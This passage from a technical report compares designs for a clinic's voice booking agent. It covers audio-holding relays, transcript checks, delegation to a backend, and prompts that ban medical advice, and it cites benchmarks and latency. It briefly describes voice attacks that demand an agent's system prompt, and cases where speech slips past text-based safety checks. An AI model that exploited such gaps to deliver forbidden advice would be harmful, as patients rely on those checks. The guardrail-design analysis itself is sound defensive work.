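4. If the text passes, the relay plays the stored audio. If the text fails, the transcript doesn't arrive or the check takes too long, the relay discards the segment and plays a safe fallback.
5. If the caller interrupts, the relay clears the audio she hasn't heard and ignores any approval that arrives afterward.

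A sideband connection can't replace the relay, because it receives only copies of the audio and can't stop the original.

The clinic's supplier has to detect pauses itself because GPT-Live has no voice activity detection (VAD) for its own output. The supplier can run its own VAD on the agent's audio or use a noise gate, which lets through only sound above a set loudness.

GPT-Live may pause partway through an answer, for example after "Two should be fine", while it is still generating the rest. If the clinic wants to check complete answers, it has to define when an answer is over, for example after a full second of silence, which adds a second of delay to every reply. Otherwise it can check each segment together with the earlier ones, which has the same weakness as checking a cascade's reply sentence by sentence.

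Matching the transcript to the audio also takes some work. The audio on GPT-Live's main WebSocket has no timestamps, according to OpenAI. The copies on a sideband connection do, so the supplier could use those to line up the audio with the transcript. But the transcript's times are approximate, and a "two" at the edge of one segment may end up in the text of the next. A gap in the transcript may mean that the agent was silent or that the network was slow, so the relay needs a time limit.

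The clinic will want more than one fallback. "I can't help with that on this line, but I can put you through to a nurse" suits a failed check. It would confuse the caller after a timeout on an answer about parking, where "Sorry, could you say that again?" would be better. If the segment was only a laugh, the transcriber may not return any text, and the best fallback is to play nothing.

To help handle interruptions, OpenAI advises developers to give each segment an ID that links its audio, transcript, verdict and playback. Suppose the agent offers Thursday, but the caller says, "Actually, make it Friday," before the relay has played the offer. Without the ID, a late approval could release the Thursday offer after the caller has changed her mind.

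### Speech the caller never heard

Discarding the audio doesn't remove the answer from the model's context. In the example, the relay discards the dose, and it should discard the rest of the answer too, or the caller will hear an offer of a nurse followed by a question about Thursday. If she hears only the offer and says, "Yes, please," the agent may confirm her appointment instead of transferring her, because the last question in the model's context is whether to keep Thursday at ten. If she asks "Why not?" instead, the agent may repeat the dose, because its context shows that it has already told her.

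The clinic can send the model an instruction along with the fallback: "The caller did not hear your last answer. She heard an offer to speak to a nurse. If she accepts, transfer her." The instruction has to take effect before the caller replies. It would be safer for the clinic's own software to look for a "yes" in the caller's transcript and transfer the call without waiting for the model.

In a very long call, the discarded words could also end up in a summary. When GPT-Live's context is more than 90% full, OpenAI starts a replacement voice engine with the original instructions, recent messages and, if ready, a summary of older messages. That summary could list the dose as something the agent told the caller. The context holds 128,000 tokens, so a booking call is unlikely to reach that point.

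The turn-based Realtime API handles discarded speech better. OpenAI's API reference, *Realtime*, lists one command that deletes an item from the conversation and another that truncates a spoken reply at the point where the caller stopped hearing it. Truncation also deletes the server's transcript of the reply, so the context doesn't keep text the caller never heard. The clinic could delete the answer about ibuprofen and add the fallback to the conversation as a text message, so that the model's next turn would start from what the caller actually heard.

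### When the text and the sound disagree

The relay checks text but plays sound. If it relies on the model transcript, it protects the caller only when the two match.

Moshi, a research model from 2024, generates text that helps to guide its speech but isn't a transcript of the finished audio, so the two can differ. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 40 long sessions in which Moshi responded to recorded human speech. Moshi's text contained sustained repetition in 26 sessions, while transcripts of its audio contained it in all 40. Across all the paper's tests of Moshi and a related model, PersonaPlex, repetition was absent from the text in about 30% of the sessions in which the audio transcripts showed it.

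Rare words are one source of disagreement between the text and the audio. The full-duplex models in *F-Actor* (2026) mispronounced some words that appeared fewer than 100 times in their training data, although the text stream had them right. Many drug names are probably rare in such data. Disagreement also increases with length. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of speech models in Mandarin, found that several models' speech matched their text less well in longer responses, often because the speech repeated phrases, left out fragments or stopped early. If the clinic's agent produces the text "I can't tell you that two is safe" and the audio loses the first five words, a check on the text approves a refusal, but the caller hears "two is safe".

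Google's CX Agent Studio includes an audio quality supervisor, an additional agent that can look for an "audio mismatch", where the generated audio differs from the text. It can run as a blocking or a concurrent check, and a mismatch triggers the same outcomes as Google's other guardrails. The supervisor doesn't check whether the reply contains medical advice, so the clinic would still need a topic check on the text. Google doesn't publish the supervisor's detection rate or how much delay blocking adds.

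For open models, researchers have measured the disagreement as a word error rate:

> word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) ÷ words in the model's text

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, simulated 90 English conversations with each of four models, aiming for ten minutes per conversation. They compared each model's text with a transcript of its audio, minute by minute.

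| Model | First minute | Fifth minute | Last minute reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2.4% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Moshi | 2.5% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| PersonaPlex | 5.8% | 9.4% | 97.9% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 10.1% | 10.3% | 98.7% |

The last column is the tenth minute for every model except Moshi, which had too few usable sessions after the ninth. By the end, PersonaPlex's and Raon's speech had broken down almost completely. Raon also had problems earlier. About six minutes into one conversation, its text was a promise to confirm something with Sarah, but the transcript of its audio read "Al can use Sparta the base expense."

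Most booking calls end within a few minutes, so the early figures matter more to the clinic. An error rate of 2.5% is about one word in a 40-word reply. That error can be harmless, as with "the", or serious, as with "can't".

The speech recognizer causes some of these errors. In *F-Actor*, the error rate was about 7.2% for one of the better model configurations and 4.5% for the reference speech, so more than half of the measured disagreement may not come from the model. The figures for MiniCPM-o could be too low, because Kim, Lee and colleagues cut off long stretches of text that the model had apparently never spoken, which can hide real omissions. In *SpokenUS* (2026), models playing customers in task-oriented conversations had higher error rates, at 10.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and up to 15.7% for others.

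No comparable rate appears to exist for GPT-Live, Gemini Live or other commercial speech-to-speech models. The clinic's supplier could measure one. OpenAI lets customers who have turned on storage download a GPT-Live session with the caller and the agent on separate channels. The supplier could make a few dozen test calls, transcribe the agent's channel and compare that transcript with the model's. Someone should then listen to the recording wherever a difference involves a drug name, a number or a negative.

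### Take a left, take Aleve

Re-transcription avoids the mismatch by running speech recognition on the agent's finished audio and checking the resulting text instead. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) does the same to score speech-to-speech agents. With this method, the check depends on the recognizer, which makes its own errors.

When the recognizer confuses two similar-sounding phrases, the check can block a harmless reply or let a forbidden one through. If the agent says "Take a left at the pharmacy" and the recognizer writes "Take Aleve at the pharmacy", the check blocks the directions because Aleve is a painkiller. If the agent says "Take Aleve for the knee" and the recognizer writes "Take a left for the knee", the check lets medical advice through.

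In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the check caught about 47 of 50 violations and raised about 100 false alarms. Suppose recognition errors hide one violation in 20 and make one harmless reply in 200 look like advice. The check would then catch about 45 violations and raise about 150 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 32% to 23%.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts recognition errors at 8% to 12% of words in noisy speech. The agent's audio should be easier to transcribe than a caller's, because the relay receives it before a poor phone line or a noisy room can degrade it. Mispronounced drug names would still cause errors. The re-transcription can then be worse than the model transcript, because a caller may well understand a slightly garbled "ibuprofen" that the recognizer turns into something else.

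OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* describes a model that could do this job. It transcribes audio as it arrives and has five delay settings. The slower settings give the model more context and can reduce errors. The clinic can supply drug names as hints, which should help the model recognize them but might also make it more likely to transcribe names the agent never said, such as Aleve. The service returns no confidence scores, so the clinic can't set a stricter rule for low-confidence words. It also corrects earlier text as more audio comes in, so a check on partial text may use words that later change.

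The speech model could also transcribe the audio itself. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) recommends this for callers' speech, after a case in which a separate recognizer transcribed "auto accident" as "otoo accident" but the voice model interpreted it correctly. In OpenAI's examples, transcribing only the latest turn this way cost three to five times as much as using the separate recognizer. For the agent's own speech, the clinic would lose an independent check, because the same model would produce the speech and transcribe it.

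A better remedy is to train the check on transcripts that contain speech recognition errors. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) did this in *AudioGuard* by turning training texts into speech and transcribing them again. Their text classifier's accuracy on the speech portion of their benchmark rose from 90.2% to 93.6%. The clinic's supplier could do the same with a few hundred sentences in the agent's own voice, including directions to the pharmacy.

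### The wait for a two-second segment

Before the relay can check a segment, the whole segment has to arrive. The delay before the caller hears it is:

> delay = segment length ÷ speed of arrival + recognition + check

The speed is 1 if the model delivers audio at speaking pace and 4 if it delivers audio four times as fast. Ranjan and colleagues estimate 180 to 220 milliseconds for recognition with Whisper-small, an open model from OpenAI, and another 50 to 100 for a small text classifier. For a segment that takes two seconds to speak, the times in milliseconds from the first sound the relay receives are:

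| | Speaking pace | Four times speaking pace |
|---|---|---|
| The whole segment has arrived | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recognition finishes | 2,180–2,220 | 680–720 |
| The check finishes and the caller hears the segment | 2,230–2,320 | 730–820 |

Pause detection adds to the delay. If the VAD waits for 200 milliseconds of silence before it closes a segment, it adds 200 milliseconds when the audio arrives at speaking pace, or 50 milliseconds if the silence, like the speech, arrives four times as fast.

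When the audio arrives at speaking pace, re-transcription causes less than a tenth of the delay. The clinic would save about 200 milliseconds by using the model's transcript, if it arrived together with the audio, and could save a similar amount with a recognizer that works while the audio is coming in. Either way, the caller would still wait about two seconds, which is long enough to make them suspect bad news.

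Shorter segments would reduce the delay, but half a second of speech is seldom enough to judge. Uneven segments also cause silences mid-answer. Suppose the audio is generated at speaking pace and a three-second segment follows the two-second one. The caller hears the first from 2.3 to 4.3 seconds, but the second isn't complete until 5 seconds and doesn't pass until 5.3, so the agent goes silent for a second between them. If the audio is generated at four times speaking pace, the second segment passes while the first is still playing, so the caller hears no gap.

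The Realtime API fits the faster case because its server produces audio faster than real time, according to OpenAI's reference. GPT-Live probably fits the slower one. OpenAI warns that buffering adds delay but doesn't say how much.

Buffering also undermines GPT-Live's main strength, its handling of interruptions. OpenAI attributes this to a single model that processes incoming and outgoing audio together. In early tests by Speak, whose language tutor uses the model, it interrupted learners almost 80% less than previous turn-based systems. That advantage depends on timing, and with buffering, the model starts speaking at the right moment but the caller hears it more than two seconds later, perhaps in the middle of her next sentence. If she says "Hello?" during the silence, the model may treat this as an interruption and stop, and the relay will then discard the answer she was waiting for.

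### What a transcript leaves out

Tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "I couldn't possibly tell you to take two", spoken with a knowing laugh, is a recommendation, but its transcript reads like a refusal. A model that processes the audio might catch this, but current models often miss it. *When Text Misleads* (2026), a benchmark of 501 questions about spoken dialogue, includes some in which the voice contradicts the words. On roughly 30% to 40% of those, audio models chose the answer that the transcript alone suggested. A booking agent has little reason to hint, so the clinic can probably accept this risk.

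The agent's voice can also change during a call. In simulations by Kim, Lee and colleagues, the similarity between Raon's voice and its own first minute fell from 0.82 in the second minute to 0.23 in the tenth. A patient who hears a new voice may think she has reached a nurse and trust the next answer as if a nurse had given it. Google's supervisor has a "speaker shift" setting for this. However, *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) tested twelve audio models on 1,818 examples and found that they struggled to detect inconsistent voices. When the models also received the other speakers' turns as text, they missed even obvious switches between male and female voices. They did much better at comparing recordings, so the clinic could have a model compare each segment with a sample of the agent's normal voice.

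AudioGuard runs two checks in parallel. SoundGuard analyzes the audio for things like a child's voice, a public figure's voice or gunfire. ContentGuard transcribes the speech and sorts the text into categories, including "Unauthorized Advice", the nearest match to the clinic's rule. Kang and colleagues used synthesized speech and collected sounds to build a benchmark with 13,535 English examples and versions in 16 other languages. They tested AudioGuard on this benchmark and four outside ones.

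AudioGuard's average accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3, when a verdict had to be right about both sound and content. Most of this lead came from recognizing voices and sounds. On the content of speech in the new benchmark, AudioGuard scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 scored 93.4%, so a clinic concerned about doses would gain almost no accuracy by choosing AudioGuard. AudioGuard was faster, taking 1.42 seconds per clip compared with 3.25 for Gemini 3, although Gemini's time included the connection to Google's service. Even 1.42 seconds is far longer than the recognition and check took in the table above.

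VoiceSHIELD checks audio without using a transcript. It uses the part of Whisper-small that converts sound into numerical features, averages those features over the whole clip, and passes the average to a small classifier. The rest of Whisper can produce a transcript at the same time. The check takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, compared with 230 to 320 milliseconds for speech recognition followed by a text check.

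Ranjan and colleagues trained and tested VoiceSHIELD on 6,310 English clips recorded by voice actors. In the test set, it caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.987. The task was fairly easy because the malicious clips were attacks on a voice agent, such as a demand for its system prompt, and the safe ones were requests like setting a timer. An agent's wrong answers, such as bad information about ibuprofen, sound much more like its right answers and are probably harder to catch.

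The design is also poorly suited to the clinic's rule, because averaging favors qualities that last through a clip, and a dose may be a single word in a long reply. Two of the seven missed clips were under two seconds long, about the length of the relay's segments.

VoiceSHIELD's results apply only to what callers say, because all its clips are commands to an agent. AudioGuard's benchmark covers both incoming and outgoing audio, but its outgoing examples are constructed clips rather than replies recorded from a working speech-to-speech agent. The clinic's supplier would have to test either system on its own agent's speech, and would have to retrain VoiceSHIELD before it could recognize medical advice.

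### Where re-transcription is worth the trouble

The best argument for re-transcription is that it doesn't depend on the voice model. A separate recognizer works from the audio the caller will hear, so it can catch a sentence that is missing from the model's own text. It also works with any supplier's audio, so the clinic can keep the same recognizer, topic check and fallbacks if it moves from GPT-Live to Gemini Live, though it should test them again with the new voice.

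Re-transcription also gives the clinic better evidence in a dispute. Air Canada's case depended on what its chatbot had told the customer, and in a dispute over a phone call, the equivalent is what the caller heard. OpenAI's stored recording contains the model's output, which would presumably include a dose that the relay discarded before the caller heard it. The clinic should therefore record and transcribe the audio the relay plays.

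But the clinic has to run or buy a separate speech recognition service, and every live reply depends on it. If recognition fails, a relay that discards whatever it can't check will play only fallbacks, so it needs a rule for sending calls to the front desk. An outside recognizer also receives the agent's side of every conversation, including patients' names and appointment times.

The clinic can get the independent record without the delay by transcribing calls after they end. This can't prevent a forbidden answer, but if the agent gives out a dose, the clinic can find out that afternoon and have a nurse call the patient back. Holding the audio during the call makes sense with a turn-based model that generates speech quickly and gives short answers. With GPT-Live, holding the audio removes much of the natural timing that would be the reason to choose that model. If every word needs approval,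 the clinic is better off with a design that writes the answer as text before converting it to speech.

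## Letting a text model decide what the voice model says

If a patient says "I'm fine" through tears, a cascade's language model receives only the words "I'm fine." Split designs are meant to keep the sound of the caller's voice while making decisions in text that the clinic can check. The clinic's control over the final wording depends on whether the audio-native model writes the reply or only speaks one written by the text model.

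### An audio-native model that answers in text

In Epic's Darth Vader, an audio-native model took in players' voices and wrote the lines that a synthesizer spoke. *FireRedChat* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a voice system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, calls the design "semi-cascaded". On the clinic's line, the system would handle the question about ibuprofen as follows:

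1. A detector tuned to the main speaker's voice marks when she is talking. If she interrupts, it stops the agent's playback.
2. A speech recognizer transcribes her words, and a small text classifier judges whether she has finished.
3. A dialogue manager reads the transcript and decides whether to call a tool, such as the booking system.
4. AudioLLM, the audio-native model, receives the original recording of her question with any tool results, and writes a reply.
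5. A synthesizer, FireRedTTS-2, speaks the reply, using her audio as a guide to tone.

The reply "Two should be fine" is text between the last two steps, so the clinic can hold the whole reply or check it sentence by sentence, as in a cascade.

AudioLLM doesn't use the transcript from the recognizer in step 2, but the topic check often needs it, because a short reply can be hard to judge without the caller's question and AudioLLM supplies only the answer. If the recognizer garbles "ibuprofen", AudioLLM may still answer the real question, but the check will compare "Two should be fine" with a garbled one. The clinic could have the model begin each reply with a short restatement of the question, which the software checks and then removes before synthesis. At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token restatement would add a quarter of a second of delay.

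Chen and colleagues say that their semi-cascaded version responds faster than their cascade because one model replaces recognition and the language model. Their latency comparison doesn't test this, because it lists only the cascade's components. The saving may also be small, because the system still transcribes the caller before deciding that she has finished.

The design also loses some of what a speech-to-speech model offers. In the usual version, the synthesizer receives only text, so it may read a gentle reply to a frightened patient in a cheerful voice. FireRedTTS-2 addresses this by also using the caller's audio. But the system still takes turns. Chen and colleagues call it full-duplex because the caller can interrupt the agent, though they acknowledge that the strict meaning also requires that the agent can interrupt the caller.

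Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence's *SOV-Omni-1-Mini* is a ready-made model for this design. It takes audio and text and outputs text, and its model page tags it for voice agents and tool calling. Its Apache 2.0 license lets the clinic's supplier run it on its own servers, so patients' recordings needn't go to an outside model provider. The model has 31 billion parameters, which take about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the supplier would need data-center hardware or a compressed version. The page lists only English, which is a problem for a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients. The supplier must also add a synthesizer, and an ordinary one would lose the caller's tone.

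GPT-Live can't write replies for a separate synthesizer because, as LiveKit notes, it has no text-only output. The clinic can move only the work behind the conversation to a text model.

### Two ways to connect a backend to GPT-Live

GPT-Live hands requests to a backend in one of two modes, and the clinic has to choose one before the call starts.

In Responses delegation, GPT-Live's service sends the request and the relevant conversation to an OpenAI text model, and the answer returns directly to the voice model. The clinic chooses the text model, writes its instructions and runs the booking tool, so it can limit the facts that go into an answer. For example, when the text model uses the tool to look up Thursday's schedule, the clinic's software can return the free times without the names of patients in the other slots. The software also receives a copy of the text model's output as it is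 generated, but checking this copy doesn't delay the original on its way to the voice model.

In client delegation, the clinic runs the backend itself and can use any model. The backend's output reaches GPT-Live only when the clinic's software sends it, so the software can first "validate, redact, combine, or discard" the result, as OpenAI puts it. If the backend writes "Two should be fine", the software can replace that with an offer to speak to a nurse.

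This mode takes more work to build. When GPT-Live requests help, its signal contains only an ID and timing information. The clinic's software has to work out the request from the transcript, which may not yet contain the whole sentence when the signal arrives. Pipecat, a software framework for voice agents, sends the backend everything said since the previous delegation, and the backend has to identify the request.

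Pipecat also lets a developer add a function that runs on each piece of the backend's output before it goes to GPT-Live. The function can rewrite the text or change whether the caller may hear it. Marking text as silent is weaker than deleting it, because GPT-Live still receives silent text as background and can use it later. Suppose the backend notes that the patient takes a blood thinner and should avoid ibuprofen. The agent might not mention this when the note arrives, but could do so two minutes later, when she asks about her knee again. The clinic should run its check on silent text too, and delete anything the agent must never say.

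Deleting an answer without replacing it is also risky. When a backend returns no text, Pipecat sends GPT-Live a message that there is no answer, and the voice model may then answer a question about ibuprofen from its own general knowledge. It is safer to replace the deleted answer with a short instruction to decline and offer a nurse. The clinic should also shorten Pipecat's default time limit of 120 seconds, because few callers will wait that long for a backend that has failed.

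OpenAI warns that delegation doesn't automatically send the caller's audio to the backend, so in both modes the backend works from text unless the clinic arranges otherwise. In FireRedChat, the model that decides on the answer receives the caller's voice. In GPT-Live, only the voice model receives it by default, so the backend may miss pain in the caller's voice when deciding whether to offer an urgent appointment. If a decision depends on sound, OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call's audio to a separate model that can process it.

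OpenAI recommends starting with Responses delegation unless a business needs its own workflow or has to review results. The clinic's ban on medical advice is a good reason to choose client delegation. However, reviewing the backend's answers covers only part of what the agent says.

### Dividing the clinic's prompt

OpenAI uses an appointment assistant for a repair company to show how to divide a prompt between GPT-Live's voice model and the backend. The voice model gets instructions on how to speak, rules about interruptions and a plain description of what the backend can do. The backend gets the booking procedure and the tools.

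For the clinic, the voice model's prompt might be:

> You are the clinic's booking assistant. Speak calmly and briefly. If the caller talks over you, stop and listen. The backend can find, book, move and cancel appointments, read preparation notes and transfer calls. Delegate these requests and any corrections or confirmations. Answer greetings yourself. Do not give medical advice, even while you wait for the backend. If the caller asks for it, say you can't help with that on this line and offer to transfer them to a nurse. If they agree, delegate the transfer. Do not reveal whether anyone has an appointment until the backend confirms that the caller may know. When the backend returns a result, report it and add nothing.

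The backend's prompt might be:

> Use the booking tools to find, book, move and cancel appointments. Before any change, get the caller's agreement to the exact day and time.
>
> Verify who is calling before you return details of any appointment.
>
> Do not give medical advice. Return preparation notes word for word. If they don't answer the question, return: "The clinic can't answer that on this line. Offer a nurse."
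>
> The caller can't hear you. Return the facts, what you have done and the next question to ask.

Both prompts contain the rules on medical advice and privacy. OpenAI recommends this for safety and privacy limits that affect what each model may say, ask or do. If only the backend's prompt banned medical advice, the voice model could answer the question about ibuprofen without delegating. If only the voice model's prompt had the ban, the voice model might pass on a question about fasting before a blood test as a question about preparation notes. The backend could then add its own advice, and the voice model might repeat it because it has just been told to report results.

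The same applies to private information. A caller who says he is a patient's employer might ask, "Is she with you this morning?" The backend must not return her appointment, and the voice model must not answer "She's just gone in" merely because her name came up earlier in the call. LiveKit's library lets the clinic change tools during a call, so the clinic can also withhold the record-lookup tool until the caller passes the identity check.

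The description of the backend's abilities also matters. LiveKit says that without guidance on what to delegate, the voice model may delegate small talk or try to answer questions it has no information about. At the clinic, it might invent the opening hours.

A business that keeps a rule in two places has to update both. If the clinic later allows its agent to explain how to prepare for a scan but changes only the backend's prompt, the voice model may refuse to pass on the explanation. OpenAI advises developers to compare both prompts with the original prompt and settle any conflicts before using them. Mistakes in the voice model's prompt are harder to fix during a call, because a business can add instructions but can't replace the existing ones. OpenAI's interface lets a business change the backend's instructions mid-call, but LiveKit's library doesn't support this.

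### A checked answer is not a checked sentence

Suppose the clinic uses client delegation, and the caller asks whether she can take ibuprofen on the morning of Thursday's blood test. The backend finds a preparation note, and the clinic's check approves this result:

> No food after midnight. The notes don't mention medicines.

GPT-Live might then tell her, "Nothing to eat after midnight, but there's no problem with ibuprofen." The check worked correctly, but the caller still received medical advice because the voice model treated the lack of a note about ibuprofen as permission to take it.

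GPT-Live normally rewords text this way. The voice model receives text that the agent should say aloud as what OpenAI calls commentary, and OpenAI says the model "is trained to paraphrase the text". Paraphrasing usually helps, because a backend's result can sound stiff when read aloud. It is dangerous where a small change in wording changes the meaning, as with a negative, a condition or a price that applies only to new patients.

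The clinic can make harmful paraphrases less likely by returning complete statements. For example, "The notes don't mention medicines" leaves more room for misinterpretation than "The clinic can't say whether to take ibuprofen before the test. Offer a nurse." The supplier could check how often the meaning changes by sending the same approved answers through GPT-Live a few dozen times and having someone listen to the results. The test should include real interruptions, since a caller who hears only the first half of a sentence may miss a condition in the second.

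Besides paraphrasing the backend's answer, the voice model can talk before the backend has returned anything. While the booking system looks for the preparation notes, GPT-Live might say, "Let me check, but ibuprofen is usually fine before a blood test." OpenAI's migration guide warns that "holding a backend result alone will not pause all speech." A slow check on the backend's answer may make this worse, because it gives the voice model more time to talk before the answer arrives.

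With client delegation, the clinic can remove one source of such talk. GPT-Live normally acknowledges a delegated request automatically, with something like "I'm checking that now." The clinic can delay the acknowledgment (OpenAI's example uses 800 milliseconds) and cancel it by sending an empty background update as soon as the delegation begins. The update also cancels any other waiting acknowledgments, but it doesn't stop the model from speaking unprompted.

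An approved answer can also go out of date if the caller changes her request while the backend is working. OpenAI's remedy is to number each version of the request and discard results for earlier versions.

How well delegation protects forbidden information depends on where that information comes from. The voice model can't reveal the time of another patient's appointment unless the clinic or a caller supplies it, so withholding the record works well. The same is true of an unannounced price, although the model could invent one. But the model probably learned the usual dose of ibuprofen in training, so it could still state the dose even if the clinic deleted it from every backend result.

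Client delegation therefore works better for enforcing confidentiality rules and controlling bookings than for banning a familiar subject. If every sentence has to pass a check, the clinic must hold GPT-Live's audio in a relay until the sentence passes, which adds a delay.

### Words that must be exact

Some sentences must be spoken exactly as written, such as the disclaimer that AB 3030 requires. Suppose the clinic's lawyer approves "An AI is answering this call. To speak to a person, press zero." GPT-Live could turn this into "Hi, I'm the clinic's virtual assistant," which leaves out how to reach a person and may not make clear that the caller is talking to an AI.

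The clinic could instruct the voice model to make the announcement. For a greeting, OpenAI tells developers to include the instructions when they create the session and send them again as commentary after it starts. As with corrective instructions, the service can acknowledge the request without the model carrying it out. LiveKit's library treats a requested reply as refused if the model hasn't started speaking within ten seconds.

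Software could compare GPT-Live's transcript with the approved announcement and play a recording if any words are missing. This would catch "virtual assistant", but only after the caller has heard it, and the transcript might not match the audio exactly. The clinic would also need its player's records to tell whether the whole announcement was played.

A fixed recording is much easier to verify. The lawyer can listen to it once, and every caller then gets the same words in the same voice. If the clinic plays the recording through its own relay, it can log when playback began and ended and whether the line was still connected. The log is good evidence that the clinic delivered the notice, though it can't prove that the caller was paying attention. Having a synthesizer read a fixed text on each call also settles the wording, but the synthesizer could mispronounce something, so a stored recording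 is better.

The best time to play an opening notice is before the clinic connects the caller to GPT-Live, when the voice model can't talk over it. Attaching a separate synthesizer to a running session is less reliable, because LiveKit warns that GPT-Live may speak at the same time and never receives the synthesizer's audio. In either case, the clinic should tell the model what the caller has already heard, or the agent may introduce itself again in different words.

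A closing notice has to play before the call ends. GPT-Live's goodbye doesn't end the call; the clinic's application has to disconnect it. When the caller says she is finished, the voice model can delegate the request to hang up, and the application then mutes the agent, plays the notice and disconnects. This prevents the agent from ending the call without the notice, but callers who hang up first still won't hear it.

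LiveKit recommends a cascade instead of GPT-Live when the wording must be exact. A clinic with one or two compulsory notices can play recordings of them, so it hardly needs to change its whole system. LiveKit's advice makes sense if the agent's ordinary answers also need approved wording, as they might at a bank that reads out loan terms. An audio-native model that answers in text would also work, and it could use the caller's tone when writing the reply.

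The table assumes that the clinic controls playback, so it can use recordings in every design.

| Design | Words fixed in advance | Checked before the caller hears them | Only monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with a blocking check | Recorded notices and set refusals | All text the model writes | Pronunciation |
| Audio-native model that answers in text, with a blocking check | Recorded notices and set refusals | All text the model writes | Pronunciation and tone |
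| Speech-to-speech model with a concurrent check | Recorded notices | None of the model's speech | Everything the model says |
| Speech-to-speech model with audio held in a relay | Recorded notices and fallbacks | A transcript of each segment | Tone, and any mismatch between transcript and sound |
| GPT-Live with Responses delegation | Recorded notices | Results from the clinic's own tools, but none of the speech | Everything the voice model says |
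| GPT-Live with client delegation | Recorded notices | The backend's answer, but not the spoken version | Everything the voice model says |

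## Measured speed, reliability and cost of the designs

A cascade gives the clinic the most control over what its agent says, but the clinic also has to know how long callers will wait, how often the agent will make mistakes and how much each call will cost. Published wait times are hard to compare because companies start and stop timing at different points.

### What a latency figure measures

In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite OpenAI's published turn-taking latency of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but they measured a wait about three times as long. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports a time between these two figures in its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses spoken reasoning questions.

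| Who measured | What the clock covers | GPT-Live's time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of the user's turn to the start of the model's response | 0.8 s |
| Artificial Analysis | Time to first audio on reasoning questions | 1.24 to 1.34 s |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | End of the caller's speech to the first sound the listener hears | 2.13 s |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | End of the caller's speech to the start of the actual answer | 2.44 s |

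GPT-Live's timestamps put the start of the answer 800 milliseconds after the caller's last word, which fits OpenAI's figure. But the timestamps mark positions in the session's audio, so they leave out the time the audio spends traveling and being processed. That added another 1,367 milliseconds, nearly the same for every reply. A round trip to OpenAI's server takes only about 42 milliseconds, so most of the added time probably passes inside OpenAI's service.

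Software frameworks for cascades also underreport the wait. Pipecat reported 2,371 milliseconds when the listener waited 2,616, and LiveKit reported 2,417 when the listener waited 3,090. The reported figures differ by 46 milliseconds, but the listener waited 474 milliseconds longer for LiveKit, mostly because of the round trip to LiveKit's cloud server. Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program, an advantage it would partly lose in a real deployment.

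Metrics with similar names can also measure different things. LiveKit's benchmark page counts "time-to-first-sentence" from the start of the session, so it measures how soon the caller hears a greeting rather than an answer.

A median doesn't show how long the slowest replies take, and callers may remember those best. Agora, a vendor of real-time audio technology, timed GPT-Live in ChatGPT and found that its median was only 205 milliseconds shorter than that of OpenAI's older Advanced Voice Mode, but its slow replies improved much more. One in ten Advanced Voice Mode replies took over 2.3 seconds, nearly double its median, while the same cutoff for GPT-Live was just 104 milliseconds above its median. GPT-Live was less consistent on the calls in Popoca Moran and colleagues' study, where the agent had to negotiate and use tools. One in twenty of its answers took more than 4.8 seconds, slightly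 worse than either cascade.

### A coaching tool built both ways

*Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon tool that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated employee. The team built one version with Nova Sonic 2, Amazon's speech-to-speech model, and another as a cascade of Amazon Transcribe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon Polly. They ran the same 148 synthetic scenarios through both versions and measured the delay on the server.

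| | Nova Sonic 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first audio | 1.4 s | 4.2 s |
| 99th percentile | 2.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Estimated cost of a ten-turn session | $0.05 | $0.39 |

The cascade was slow even though every stage streamed its output to the next. Without streaming, the wait exceeded eight seconds.

But the cascade followed its instructions better. Four language models rated the transcripts on a five-point scale, and all four scored the cascade more than 1.5 points higher on keeping its role. Three also scored it that much higher on following directives, such as an instruction to react defensively to criticism. Human annotators confirmed that the role-keeping scores were reliable, but they didn't rate compliance with directives.

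To test whether the cascade's advantage came from Claude Sonnet rather than from the design, Wu and colleagues reran the cascade with Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker and cheaper model. Haiku's scores were statistically equivalent to Sonnet's, within a margin of one point, on eight of nine measures. They conclude that the advantage comes from the cascade's ability to use any adequate text model.

The rerun shows that the cascade didn't need the stronger Claude model. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the architecture, because Nova Sonic 2 is a different model from both Haiku and Sonnet, which come from the same family. A cleaner test would compare a speech model with the text model it was built on. The closest result is for Raon, which kept its assigned role less often than its underlying text model. That supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion, but Raon is a small research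 model.

Amazon put the cascade into production, and more than 40,000 managers used it in six months. People rehearsing an awkward conversation may tolerate a four-second pause more readily than patients changing an appointment would. The directives concerned personality, so the study doesn't show how either version would handle a ban on medical advice.

One part of the study does test a confidentiality rule. In 28 of the 148 conversations, the simulated manager revealed a confidential performance rating. Four language models checked the transcripts afterward, and each caught all 28. Their precision ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, and most of the false alarms were indirect references to a rating. Precision would be lower on the clinic's calls, where violations are much rarer, but the result is encouraging for a clinic that reviews its calls at the end of the day.

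### One recorded caller, three agents

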